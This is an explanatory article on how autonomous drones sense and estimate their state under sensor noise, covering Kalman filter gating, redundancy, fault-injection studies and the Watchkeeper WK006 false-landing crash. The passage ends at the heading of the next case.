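# How reliably autonomous drones perceive and decide under sensor noise and in unfamiliar conditions

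## What does an autonomous drone have to sense and decide?

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies its mission without a person steering it. Companies use them to deliver parcels and to inspect bridges and power lines, and armies use them as weapons. A person may still choose the destination and monitor the flight, but onboard software keeps the aircraft level and on its route, and reacts to obstacles. The software's information about the outside world comes mainly from sensors, all of which are sometimes wrong.

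*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors take measurements, and perception software turns them into information a planner can use, such as the presence of a person six metres away. The planner predicts what could happen next and chooses a course of action. Low-level controllers carry it out, and the cycle repeats.

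### One delivery flight

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is a good example because a public noise study describes its flights phase by phase. *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), by the consultancy Environmental Science Associates (ESA), uses Amazon's figures for the flight profile. The drone weighs about 35 kg, carries up to 2.3 kg, takes off vertically and then flies on wings like an aeroplane.

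Some decisions are made before launch. Amazon describes planning software that builds a detailed model of the area and draws flight paths around known buildings, bridges and power lines. The drone then climbs to about 35 m, tilts into winged flight and cruises at 30 m/s (58.3 knots), 55 to 85 m above the ground. While cruising, it mainly has to track its own position and detect approaching aircraft.

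Near the customer's address, the drone slows to a halt at about 43 m, then spends 27 seconds descending to 4 m, where it drops the package. The map is least useful here because, as Amazon points out, satellite images may not show a trampoline or a clothesline. Amazon also counts wires among the hardest things to detect in low flight. The drone checks that the drop area is clear using stereo vision, which works out distance by comparing the views of two cameras, and machine-learning detectors for people and animals. According to ESA, the drone aborts the delivery if it detects a person, animal or object within 5 m of the delivery point.

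A much faster loop runs continuously to keep the aircraft in the air. According to the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines the sensor readings into a state estimate. This gives the drone's current position, velocity and attitude (how it is tilted and which way it points), with an uncertainty for each. A controller compares the estimate with the drone's intended position and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to correct the difference. A mixer converts the result into a command for each motor. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and combine them into 250 readings.

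The controller only has an estimate of the drone's position. If that estimate is two metres too high, even a perfect controller will fly the drone two metres too low.

### The sensors and what distorts them

*Accelerometers and gyroscopes* measure acceleration and rate of rotation. They don't rely on an outside signal that buildings could block, but they register only changes in motion. To estimate position, the software has to add up acceleration over time to get speed, then add up speed to get position, and any error accumulates at each step. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, after ten seconds the estimated speed is off by 0.5 m/s and the estimated position by 2.5 m. Motor vibration and temperature changes produce errors of this sort, so the estimator needs other sensors to correct the drift.

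A *barometer* measures air pressure, which falls with height. Air rushing over the drone's body also changes the pressure. PX4's *Static Pressure Buildup* describes the typical symptom. When the drone stops, the pressure inside its hull drops, so the barometer shows a greater height and the drone sinks to compensate for the false reading.

A receiver for *global navigation satellite systems* (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Near buildings, some signals bounce off walls before reaching the receiver. The longer path makes the satellite seem farther away and shifts the calculated position. PX4 advises against estimating height from GPS alone, without a barometer, because of these reflections.

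A *magnetometer* is an electronic compass, and the drone's own wiring can disturb it. ArduPilot's *Magnetic Interference*, a guide from another open-source autopilot project, explains that the field from a loop of supply current grows with the current and the area of the loop. The field weakens with the cube of distance, so a compass on a mast twice as far from the wiring picks up about an eighth of the disturbance. Steel-framed buildings, reinforced concrete and power lines also bend the Earth's field, although the guide says nobody has objectively tested how much they affect a compass in flight. High-rise buildings can distort the compass reading and reflect satellite signals at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together.

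The remaining sensors describe the surroundings. Of the three, a *camera* gives the richest picture for recognising what an object is. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) note in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* that darkness, smoke and reflective surfaces degrade that picture. Motion blur and a low sun do too. IEEE Spectrum reports that event cameras, whose pixels register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, largely avoid blur and glare and work in the dark. However, they perform poorly where contrast is low, so a grey wire against a grey sky would probably still be hard to detect.

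*Lidar* measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It works at night because it supplies its own light, but dense smoke scatters the beam. *Radar* measures distance with radio waves, which pass through smoke and dust. It also measures an object's speed directly, whereas a camera or lidar needs several frames, but it lacks detail. Mandaokar and Rinner threw balls towards their radar 300 times in light and darkness and found mean position errors of up to 0.93 m along one axis. Another 90 throws in smoke gave a similar spread, so the radar worked about as well in smoke as in clear air. An error of that size matters a good deal when a drone is flying near a clothesline.

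### Kinds of error, and unfamiliar conditions

Engineers separate sensor errors by how they behave, because each kind needs a different remedy.

- *Noise* is random error. A drone hovering at exactly 10 m gets height readings that jump about around 10 m. Averaging helps: the mean of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the scatter of one.
- A *bias* pushes readings one way. The barometer error from air flowing over the hull is a bias, and averaging does nothing to it, because every reading taken at that speed is off in the same direction.
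- A *fault* makes readings wrong or absent, as when a barometer breaks and freezes at one value. PX4 switches to the next barometer in its order of priority if it detects such a fault and the drone carries a spare.
- *Missing data* can also occur when nothing has broken. Under a wide bridge a healthy GNSS receiver may deliver no position at all.

Machine-learning software can fail even when every sensor works as designed. A detector learns from examples, and its measured accuracy applies to conditions like those examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned on and those it meets in use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In their notation, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. For instance,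 the pixels showing a person on a lawn are very different after dark, but the correct label is still "person."

A shift in operating conditions can also affect ordinary sensors. When Amazon began flying in the Phoenix area of Arizona, it had designed its drone for more dust than elsewhere, but flight data showed that dust could still sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor. Amazon says that this never caused a safety event in service, and that it paused flights while it changed the fleet.

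An *out-of-distribution input* is a single input unlike the training data. Suppose a delivery drone's detector has learned to recognise people from above, and a customer is waiting under a large umbrella. Even if the weather, the town and the camera are all familiar, that image is not. Whether a drone can notice this by itself is a separate research problem.

The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, terrain and speed. A delivery drone's domain might allow flights in light rain and daylight, up to 120 m above the ground. Safety claims hold only inside the domain. But a drone inside its domain can still be outside its training data, and Hodge and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The developers may have collected too few examples of some permitted condition, or the model may have failed to learn from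 the examples it had. If the domain includes dusk but few training images were taken then, the drone is allowed to fly in light that is unfamiliar to its model.

### Failure rates, missed obstacles and false alarms

Aviation engineers usually express reliability as a *failure rate per flight hour*, the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the hours flown. Amazon reports 1,070 test hours on more than 6,300 MK30 flights, or roughly ten minutes a flight. If one motor had failed in that time, the rate would be about 0.9 motor failures per 1,000 flight hours. The figure has to specify the kind of failure because people would tolerate aborted deliveries more often than drones falling onto a street.

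Accuracy scores for perception software do not translate directly into such a rate. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Computing on the Fly*, a report on drone computing, that a 0.1% error rate may be acceptable in a system that recommends products but catastrophic in flight control. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so at that error rate it gets 36 wrong. Most of those errors may do no harm, because the next image corrects them. The dangerous errors come in runs, when the same glare or odd background spoils every image until it is too late to recover.

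There are also two kinds of error. A *missed obstacle* is a real object that the software fails to report, so the drone may fly into a wire or drop a parcel on someone. A *false alarm* is a report of an object that isn't there. A robot on the ground can often respond by stopping, and lose only some time. A drone on wings needs forward speed to stay up, and even one that can hover uses battery while it waits. If it swerves away from an aircraft that doesn't exist, it may leave a route that planners had checked for obstacles and enter airspace that nobody checked. If it gives up the flight, it may have to land somewhere unplanned. heise online's *Amazon Prime Air* describes how the MK30 does this, hovering while its cameras and radar search for a spot free of people, animals and objects. An unnecessary emergency landing therefore depends on the same perception that has just produced the false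 alarm.

Designers can trade missed obstacles against false alarms. A detector that reports an obstacle on weak evidence misses fewer obstacles but raises more false alarms. Waiting until an obstacle appears in several images reduces false alarms, but the drone keeps moving in the meantime.

### How perception limits speed

To stop in time, a drone needs room for its reaction and for its braking. At speed v, with delay t and braking at a, the stopping distance is

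d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, takes 0.3 s to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows at 5 m/s². It travels 4.5 m during the delay and 22.5 m while braking, or 27 m in all. If its cameras first detect a wire 20 m away, it hits the wire at about 8 m/s. Faster computing alone would not prevent the collision, because braking takes 22.5 m even with no delay. With the 0.3 s delay, the drone can fly no faster than about 12.7 m/s if it is to stop within 20 m.

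| Speed | Distance during 0.3 s delay | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 15 m/s | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 27 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 m | 90 m | 99 m |

The bottom row uses the MK30's cruising speed, but the delay and braking are assumptions, not Amazon's figures. In ESA's profile, the drone takes 30 seconds to slow from cruise to a standstill, an average deceleration of only 1 m/s². The aircraft could probably brake much harder in an emergency, but this routine deceleration helps explain why the planners route it around known obstacles beforehand.

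Swerving often takes less room than stopping. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed how perception delay limits a robot's safe speed among static obstacles when it steers around them without slowing. Mandaokar and Rinner use their result in the form

v_max = R / (t + 2√(r/a))

where R is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle, r is how far the drone must move sideways and a is now its sideways acceleration. For the drone above, with 0.8 m to move, the limit comes to about 18 m/s. So at 15 m/s it could get around a pole that it could not stop for. A wire across the path leaves only over or under, and then the drone needs the wire's height. An error of nearly a metre, like the one in the radar tests, could steer it into the wire. The formula is also slightly generous to quadrotors (drones with four rotors), which have to tilt before they can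 accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the analysis to include that extra delay.

Range matters far more than delay in this formula, at least over short distances. With 2 m of range and 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, Mandaokar and Rinner calculate that cutting the delay from 26 to 7 milliseconds raises the top speed from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. Extending the range from 2 to 8 m, with the delay fixed at 15 milliseconds, raises it from 3.44 to 13.78 m/s. Their drone took 75 milliseconds from first detecting a ball to commanding an evasive move, mostly because it waited until it had tracked the ball well enough to justify moving. It took about a third of a second to get out of the way. It dodged the ball in all 59 flight trials, at up to 5 m/s. A ball in flight is probably an easier radar target than a thin branch among other branches, where the returns become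 noisy.

Delay also varies. Butler and colleagues warn that machine-learning software for perception and planning rarely has a guaranteed maximum running time. If a delay of 0.3 s occasionally stretches to 0.6 s, the drone at 15 m/s travels another 4.5 m before it responds, so a speed limit based on the average delay will sometimes be too high.

If an obstacle is moving toward the drone, their speeds add and the drone has less time to react. This makes other aircraft the hardest case for detect and avoid, the function that finds them and keeps the drone clear. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that can track an aircraft with 95% probability once it spans about 14 pixels. A six-rotor drone reaches that size at 287 m and a larger winged one at 525 m. In a head-on approach, the calculated time to react is 14.35 seconds for the smaller aircraft and 13.12 seconds for the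 larger, which can be tracked from farther away but closes about twice as fast. These are maximum times, and haze or a low sun would shorten them.

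## How does a sensor error become a wrong flight command?

A wrong reading does harm only if the drone acts on it. On most autopilots, readings first pass through a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines them into an estimate of the drone's state. PX4 and ArduPilot both use an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear equations of motion. The filter discards readings that look impossible, but plausible errors get through, and some readings reach the controller without being checked by the filter.

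### Predict, compare, correct

PX4's main filter tracks 24 numbers, including position, velocity, attitude, wind speed and the biases of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. Height alone is enough to show how the filter works.

The filter first *predicts* the current height, x, from its last height estimate and the accelerometer readings. It also keeps a variance, P, which is the square of the prediction's typical error. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that this typical error grows between corrections.

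Then the filter *compares*. When a sensor reports a height z, the filter calculates the innovation, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction:

y = z − x

The innovation is rarely zero, because the prediction and the sensor both have errors. If R is the variance of the sensor noise and the two errors are independent, the innovation has the variance

S = P + R

Finally, the filter *corrects*. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction K called the gain:

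K = P / S

new estimate = x + K·y

new variance = (1 − K)·P

The Kalman gain K is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise, so the estimate ends up very near the reading. K falls toward 0 as the sensor becomes noisier relative to the prediction, and the reading then has little effect on the estimate.

In the full filter, one reading corrects several estimates at once. The filter tracks how their errors are related, so a GPS position can also improve the estimates of velocity, tilt and gyroscope bias, according to ArduPilot. A wrong reading can spread errors to several estimates in the same way. According to PX4, a distorted magnetic field can degrade the tilt estimate in its automatic compass mode. A drone with a wrong tilt estimate accelerates sideways when commanded to hover.

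Before correcting, the filter checks whether the innovation is plausible. A three-sigma gate accepts a reading only if

|y| ≤ 3√S

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of good readings pass a three-sigma test. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a general form of the test, based on the squared innovation divided by S. This value follows a chi-squared distribution when the filter's model is correct, so engineers can choose a threshold for any false-rejection rate. For a single height reading, three sigma corresponds to a threshold of 9.

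### A sudden error and a slow one

Suppose a drone is hovering at 60 m with lidar as its only height source. The filter predicts a height of 60 m with variance P of 0.25 m² (a typical error of 0.5 m), and the lidar's noise variance R is 0.04 m² (0.2 m). Their sum, S, is 0.29 m², and its square root is 0.54 m, so the three-sigma gate is about ±1.6 m. The gain, P/S, is 0.86. An ordinary reading of 60.4 m gives an innovation of 0.4 m, which is inside the gate, so the filter raises its estimate by 0.86 × 0.4 m, to 60.34 m.

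Now the lidar reads 0.5 m, perhaps because a loose strap has swung into the beam. The innovation is −59.5 m, or about 110 standard deviations, so the filter rejects the reading. Without the gate, the same calculation would have lowered the estimate to less than 9 m, and the controller would have commanded a climb of more than 50 m.

A slow error is much harder to catch. Suppose the lidar develops a bias that grows by 0.01 m per update, and P returns to 0.25 m² before each update. The first innovation is 0.01 m. Because the filter moves 86% of the way to each reading, the innovations level off at about 0.012 m, less than a hundredth of the gate. Every reading passes, and the estimate follows the bias upwards. At 10 updates a second, the estimate is about 6 m too high after a minute. The controller still holds the *estimated* height at 60 m, so the drone is at about 54 m.

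Lowering the filter's estimate variance P to 0.01 m² does not correct the error. The gate narrows to ±0.67 m, but the innovations settle at 0.05 m, so the readings still pass and the estimate is still about 6 m wrong.

As a drone lands, air from its propellers hits the ground and raises the pressure below the drone, so the barometer shows too low a height. According to PX4's *Using the ECL EKF*, an older edition of its filter manual, the controller may then command a climb, and the drone rises again just before touching down.

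One remedy is to test a series of innovations together instead of testing each one separately. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) compares the two approaches on a satellite's attitude filter. Testing single innovations caught a brief spike but did poorly when the sensor kept dropping out, while testing the series caught both faults. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a moving average for each sensor to detect slow degradation.

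Averaging the innovations would not reveal the drift in time to save the drone in the lidar example. If the innovations scatter as widely as S predicts, an average shift of 0.012 m would take about half an hour to stand out at three sigma, and the drone would be on the ground after ten minutes. A more precise prediction would shorten the wait, but real filters also estimate vertical speed, so they would treat the drift as a slow climb, and the innovations would shrink back towards zero. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations of a sudden fault, where the innovation peaked when the fault began and then fell sharply even though the fault was still there. An alarm based on innovations therefore has to detect a fault as it begins.

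The textbook also suggests having the filter estimate the bias along with its other quantities. That needs a second height source, because lidar readings alone can't show whether the drone has risen or the lidar has drifted. PX4 estimates barometer bias this way, using satellite height as the reference that doesn't drift.

### How bad data gets past the test

PX4 does not apply the innovation test to the accelerometers and gyroscopes, which together form an inertial measurement unit (IMU). The filter uses IMU data only in the prediction step. When an IMU goes wrong, the prediction goes wrong too, and correct readings from other sensors appear to be errors. PX4's manual gives the example of heavy vibration, which can push the predicted height so far off that the filter rejects correct barometer readings. Widening the gate helps the filter accept those readings, but it also lets through larger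 barometer errors.

*Logic that reads the raw sensor* bypasses the filter. In the lidar example, the filter rejected the reading of 0.5 m. But if a separate landing detector reads the lidar directly and stops the motors whenever the height is below 1 m, the same reading will stop them at 60 m and the drone will fall, even though the state estimate is correct. False landing detection has contributed to real accidents.

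*Resets* cause trouble because the filter must eventually accept a sensor it has been rejecting. A question on PX4's forum, *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, explains why. If GPS disappears for ten seconds, the prediction may drift so far that the filter rejects the good readings when they return. The prediction would then keep drifting, and the filter would keep rejecting the readings. Autopilots therefore discard the prediction after a while. In PX4, if the range finder (a downward-pointing distance sensor such as a lidar) is the active height source, the filter resets to its reading after 5 seconds of inconsistent data. For a GPS glitch, ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* lists a delay of about 7 seconds.

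If the lidar in the example stays stuck at 0.5 m, the gate rejects its readings for only 5 seconds. The filter then sets its height estimate to 0.5 m, and the controller commands a climb of 59.5 m. If a barometer were also supplying height, PX4 would mark the lidar as faulty and continue without it.

Pilots have reported flights that fit this pattern. In *EKF mg hgt timeout*, a user describes an indoor drone that shot up to the ceiling after a warning that the filter had reset to the range finder. The user had to cut the motors. In *How does the firmware handle faulty lidar measurements?*, another pilot had commanded a height of 10 m when the drone climbed sharply. In the log, the estimated height had suddenly fallen below zero.

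A third report, *EKF2 Height Reset Snapping to Baro raw height, 40m alt difference*, describes a windy flight with modified PX4 software. A spike in barometer pressure triggered a reset that raised the height estimate by about 40 m, while GPS showed a steady height of about 26 m above the take-off point. A controller that tried to descend 40 m to correct the error would fly into the ground. These reports are users' own readings of their logs, so they show that such jumps occur but not how often.

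The designer has to choose which sensor errors to risk. ArduPilot, for example, has a setting for how uncertain the position estimate may become before the filter resets to GPS. A larger value lets the filter ignore bigger GPS glitches, but it also lets compass and IMU errors push the estimate farther off before the reset.

*Stale timestamps* make a correct reading wrong. Sensor data arrives with different delays, so PX4 buffers the readings and runs its filter slightly behind real time to match each reading to the moment it was taken. It then uses the stored IMU data to bring the estimate up to the present. This works only if the configured delays are right. If a drone is descending at 3 m/s and the filter treats a lidar reading from 0.2 s ago as current, the height is 0.6 m too great. That is well inside the ±1.6 m gate, so the filter accepts it. At 15 m/s, the same delay puts a position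 reading 3 m behind the drone. A hover test wouldn't reveal either error, because both disappear when the drone stops moving.

*Gaps in the data* leave the filter with only its prediction. After ten seconds, a small accelerometer bias like the one described earlier could put the height estimate off by 2.5 m. If P has grown to match, the gate has widened to ±7.5 m and the gain is above 0.99. The first reading after the gap could then be 7 m wrong and still pass, and the estimate would jump almost all the way to it. If P has stayed too small, the filter rejects a good reading. In a simulated flight shown in the older PX4 manual, the filter went back to assuming the aircraft was stationary at its last known position after ten seconds without GPS data, which is a poor assumption for a drone drifting in the wind.

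### Why spare sensors help less than expected

A drone with two sensors of the same kind can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. If it has three, it can use the median reading. For example, if three gyroscopes report 2, 3 and 250 degrees per second, the drone uses 3 rather than the faulty 250.

How well an autopilot handles a faulty sensor depends a lot on whether it chooses between sensors before or after filtering their data. By default, PX4 selects a sensor first and passes its data to a single filter. According to the manual, this protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one that sends seriously inaccurate data. Operators can instead run a separate filter for each pairing of IMU and magnetometer, and the software then uses the filter whose data are most consistent. This can isolate a sensor that has frozen or suddenly developed a bias. Two IMUs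 and two magnetometers require four filters, the number the developers tested with an acceptable processor load.

Voting among sensors works only if they fail independently. *LIVE-RIS* (2026), a project that flew a radio-reflecting panel under a quadcopter, used a widely used flight controller with three different IMUs and a filter for each. Two of the IMUs share a temperature-controlled, vibration-isolated board, and the third is mounted directly on the flight controller. If the temperature control failed, the two on the shared board could drift the same way, and a median vote would then discard the healthy third IMU.

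Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace much of the work on this problem to the nuclear industry, which has included shared causes in its risk calculations since the 1970s. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction β of failures has a shared cause. Suppose a sensor has a probability q = 10⁻⁴ of failing in any flight hour. If two such sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the chance is

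β·q + ((1 − β)·q)² = 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

When shared causes of failure are included, both sensors fail once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second sensor is still worth carrying because it makes a total failure 20 times rarer than with one sensor, but the designer who assumed independence expected it to be 10,000 times rarer. A third sensor of the same kind would barely help, because the shared causes account for more than 99% of total failures and would disable it too.

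The result depends almost entirely on β, and the 5% used here is only an assumption. A manufacturer would need failure records from a large fleet to measure β. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that a raised potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk in its assessments of equipment problems. Common-cause failure seems unlikely to matter less for drone sensors, because they share a small airframe, a power supply and usually a processor.

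Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of error, but they measure different things. A barometer measures height relative to a pressure level, while a lidar measures the distance to whatever is below. When a drone flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground, the lidar reading stays the same although the drone is climbing. According to PX4, its filter may then reject the lidar readings even though the lidar is working correctly.

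### Breaking the sensors on purpose

Researchers test autopilots by deliberately corrupting sensor data and recording what the aircraft does, a method called *fault injection*. In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience in the Presence of Inertial Measurement Unit Faults* (2024), Khan, Ivaki and Madeira simulated 840 flights with injected faults, using the PX4 autopilot. They disturbed the accelerometers, the gyroscopes or both for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds, starting 90 seconds after take-off. They used seven kinds of fault: zeros, a frozen value, a fixed value, random values, added noise, the sensor's minimum value and its maximum value.

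A mission counted as failed if the drone crashed or triggered its failsafe, a preset emergency response. Without faults, all ten reference missions succeeded.

| Condition | Missions failed | Crashes, as a share of failures | Failsafes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second faults | 80% | 73% | 27% |
| 5-second faults | 85% | 73% | 27% |
| 10-second faults | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| 30-second faults | 90% | 34% | 66% |
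| Accelerometers only | 73% | 77% | 23% |
| Gyroscopes only | 88% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | 96% | 47% | 53% |

Extending a fault from 2 to 30 seconds raised the failure rate by only ten percentage points, so most of the damage happened early. The shortest faults caused more crashes than the longest, in about 58% of all flights compared with 30%. This may be because the failsafe took at least 1.9 seconds to respond. By then, a two-second fault was almost over, and the drone had to recover with a corrupted state estimate.

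The kind of fault mattered more than how long it lasted. When accelerometers reported only zeros, 67.5% of missions succeeded, and with added noise 60% did. When gyroscopes reported only zeros, 40% succeeded, probably because a drone in steady, straight flight hardly rotates, so zero is nearly correct. No more than 5% of missions succeeded when either sensor was stuck at its highest or lowest value.

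These percentages measure how often a mission failed once a fault occurred, not how often drones fail in service. Khan and colleagues assumed that each fault hit all the redundant sensors together, so PX4's usual switch to a spare could not help. They also chose many extreme values and did not weight them by how often such faults occur. To get a failure rate per flight hour, an engineer would multiply the share of failed missions by the fault's hourly frequency. For example, if a common-cause fault disabled all of a drone's IMUs 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, and 96% of those faults ended the mission, about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ missions would fail per flight hour.

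In *Critical Sensor Failure Analysis for Proactive Mitigation in Secure System-on-Chip for UAVs* (2024), Parmar, Sundar and colleagues measured how much time there is to react to a sensor fault before a drone fails. They ran PX4 on a real flight controller connected to a simulated hovering drone, and defined failure as leaving a 2 m radius, overturning or being forced to land. With extreme gyroscope readings, the drone failed after about 0.9 seconds. Accelerometer faults took 1.7 to 3.2 seconds to cause a failure, and GPS faults took 2.8 to 5.6 seconds. Barometer faults never caused a failure, and only one of the three magnetometer faults did, after nearly two minutes.

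Starting an emergency landing took about 0.35 seconds, which left 0.56 seconds to detect the worst gyroscope fault. The failsafe that Khan and colleagues tested needed more than three times as long. The two groups used different set-ups, but the comparison suggests that PX4's default response comes too late for a complete gyroscope failure. A learned fault detector can also be too slow. The most accurate of the four that Parmar and colleagues assessed reached 96% accuracy, but needed 0.74 seconds for one check on the onboard chip they studied. A separate graphics processor ran the same check in under a tenth of a millisecond, but encrypting and signing the data to send it there took about two seconds. This delay was a limitation of one chip design in 2024, and faster encryption hardware could remove it.

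When a fault occurs also matters, because an autopilot runs different code during takeoff, cruise and landing. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool that injects faults across these flight modes in ArduPilot and PX4. The tool found unsafe situations 2.4 times as efficiently as an earlier method and uncovered ten previously unknown bugs in the handling of IMU and GPS failures. The autopilots' developers had confirmed two of these bugs when the paper appeared. Tests that always inject the fault at the same point, as Khan and colleagues did at 90 seconds, could miss such bugs.

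PX4 now has a built-in command for injecting failures. Its documentation, *failure injection*, warns that the software may accept a command for a failure that the simulator does not support. A drone can therefore appear to survive a fault that never happened, so testers need to check the sensor log before counting the flight as a success.

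## What have investigators found when a drone misread its height or motion?

At least four drones have crashed after their software registered a landing in mid-air: two of the British Army's Watchkeepers and two of Amazon's MK30s. The software then went on to the next step of its landing routine, which pushes the nose down on the Watchkeeper and stops the motors on the MK30. When NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars, its software had probably miscalculated how fast it was moving sideways.

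### How a Watchkeeper detects a landing

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 11 m and a maximum weight of 500 kg. It takes off and lands on wheels. The crew sends commands from a ground station, but only the onboard flight computer moves the control surfaces. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the British military's official investigation of the second crash, describes the computer's landing logic in unusual detail.

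A prototype had a switch on the main landing gear that showed when the wheels were on the ground. Thales UK, which led the aircraft's development, removed it. The same switch had sometimes failed on the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner, and rough landing strips made damage more likely. The production aircraft does have a switch on its nose wheel, but this only keeps the radar and a high-powered laser from operating on the ground. The flight computer ignores it when deciding whether the aircraft has landed, and goes through these steps instead:

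1. It starts looking for a touchdown when the laser altimeters, two lidars that point downwards, read less than 1 m for 0.1 seconds.
2. It registers a touchdown if a − q stays above 7 for 0.1 seconds. Here a is roughly the extra vertical acceleration compared with steady flight, in m/s², and q is the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping.
3. If the aircraft seems to have bounced, the computer waits for a second, gentler jolt, with a above 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. It then sets its status to "on the ground."
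4. If the aircraft isn't rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first step, the computer aborts the landing and climbs away.

In a normal landing, the main wheels hit the runway first and jolt the aircraft upwards, so a becomes positive. The nose then drops, so q becomes negative. Both changes raise a − q, but a dropping nose can be enough without the jolt. If the nose drops at 12 degrees per second while the aircraft accelerates downwards at 4 m/s², a − q is −4 − (−12) = 8, and the computer registers a touchdown. An ordinary manoeuvre at any height can produce those numbers, so the test depends on the height condition in the first step to rule out an aircraft that is still flying.

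### WK006: cloud below the aircraft

On 2 November 2015, the drone WK006 returned to Boscombe Down airfield in southern England in fog, with a cloud base below 100 ft and visibility of 200 m. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order, so the drone used GPS.

A Watchkeeper switches on its laser altimeters at the start of the approach, which in this case was about 110 m above the ground. They could not have measured the distance to the ground from that height. The Defence Safety Authority notes that the aircraft's technical manual gives their range as 1 to 30 m. Their manufacturer, Noptel, gives 50 m, or up to 80 m over a white surface. The altimeters could still pick up light reflected from cloud just below the aircraft.

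On the first approach, the two altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 m. Readings that low should have triggered an abort for flying too close to the ground, but the crew had disabled that abort in advance, following their reference cards for landing in cloud. The override existed mainly because cloud below the aircraft caused false proximity warnings, but it didn't stop the landing detector from using the same altimeter readings. The detector started checking for a touchdown, didn't register one within 2.8 seconds and aborted the approach.

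The computer got further through its landing sequence on the second approach. The altimeters again read less than 1 m, and the aircraft pitched down to reach its glide path. That movement satisfied the touchdown test, and the computer registered a touchdown and a bounce. But the 2.8-second limit expired before it could set its status to "on the ground," so it aborted again. Both times, the crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT," which did not indicate that the altimeters were reading less than 1 m at a height of more than 90 m.

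Before the third approach, the crew selected the master override, which disables all automatic aborts. They could still abort manually.

| Time before impact | Height above ground | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0 s | 362 ft (110 m) | Altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m, and the computer starts looking for a touchdown |
| 58.5 s | 325 ft (99 m) | After registering a touchdown and a bounce, the computer sets its status to "on the ground" |
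| 22.5 s | 136 ft (41 m) | Altimeters read 0.58 and 1.61 m, and the computer rejects both as inconsistent |
| 1.5 s | 23 ft (7 m) | The computer pushes the nose down |
| 0 s | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway with its nose 35 degrees down |

For nearly a minute, the aircraft flew normally down its glide path with its status set to "on the ground." The status had no effect until the aircraft was 7 m above the runway, where a Watchkeeper starts to level out for landing. The computer then skipped to the step that follows touchdown, which is to press the nose wheel onto the runway so that it can steer.

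The third row of the table shows that the software did check the altimeters. When the aircraft was closer to the runway, the software compared their readings with each other and with the GPS height, and correctly rejected them. But this happened 36 seconds after the false landing, and rejecting the altimeters did not cancel the status that the computer had already derived from them.

The fault lay in the weakness described earlier, where separate logic reads a raw sensor and bypasses the checks on the state estimate, and not in the estimate itself. When one laser altimeter read 0.34 m, the same computer recorded a height of 362 ft (110 m) from air pressure. The Defence Safety Authority concluded that the software did not guard adequately against false laser readings, because it did not compare them with barometric or GPS height when it began using them. Even a crude comparison would have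 caught the error, because 110 m is far more than barometric or GPS height is normally off by. The second altimeter did not help because the same cloud was under both.

The inquiry named three causal factors: the cloud, the use of laser heights so early in the approach, and flawed software logic. It found that the altimeters were working. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or start its post-landing actions in flight.

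These findings are well supported. The investigators had the flight computer's data and extracts from the document that specifies its logic, and they checked the analysis by Elbit Systems, which supplied the air vehicle, against the recorded events. The conclusion that cloud caused the false readings relies most on inference. Elbit reached it because low cloud was known to be present and dense cloud strongly reflects the laser's wavelength. No other explanation fits as well, since the altimeters worked and all three approaches began with the same kind of reading.

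### WK031: turbulence close to the runway

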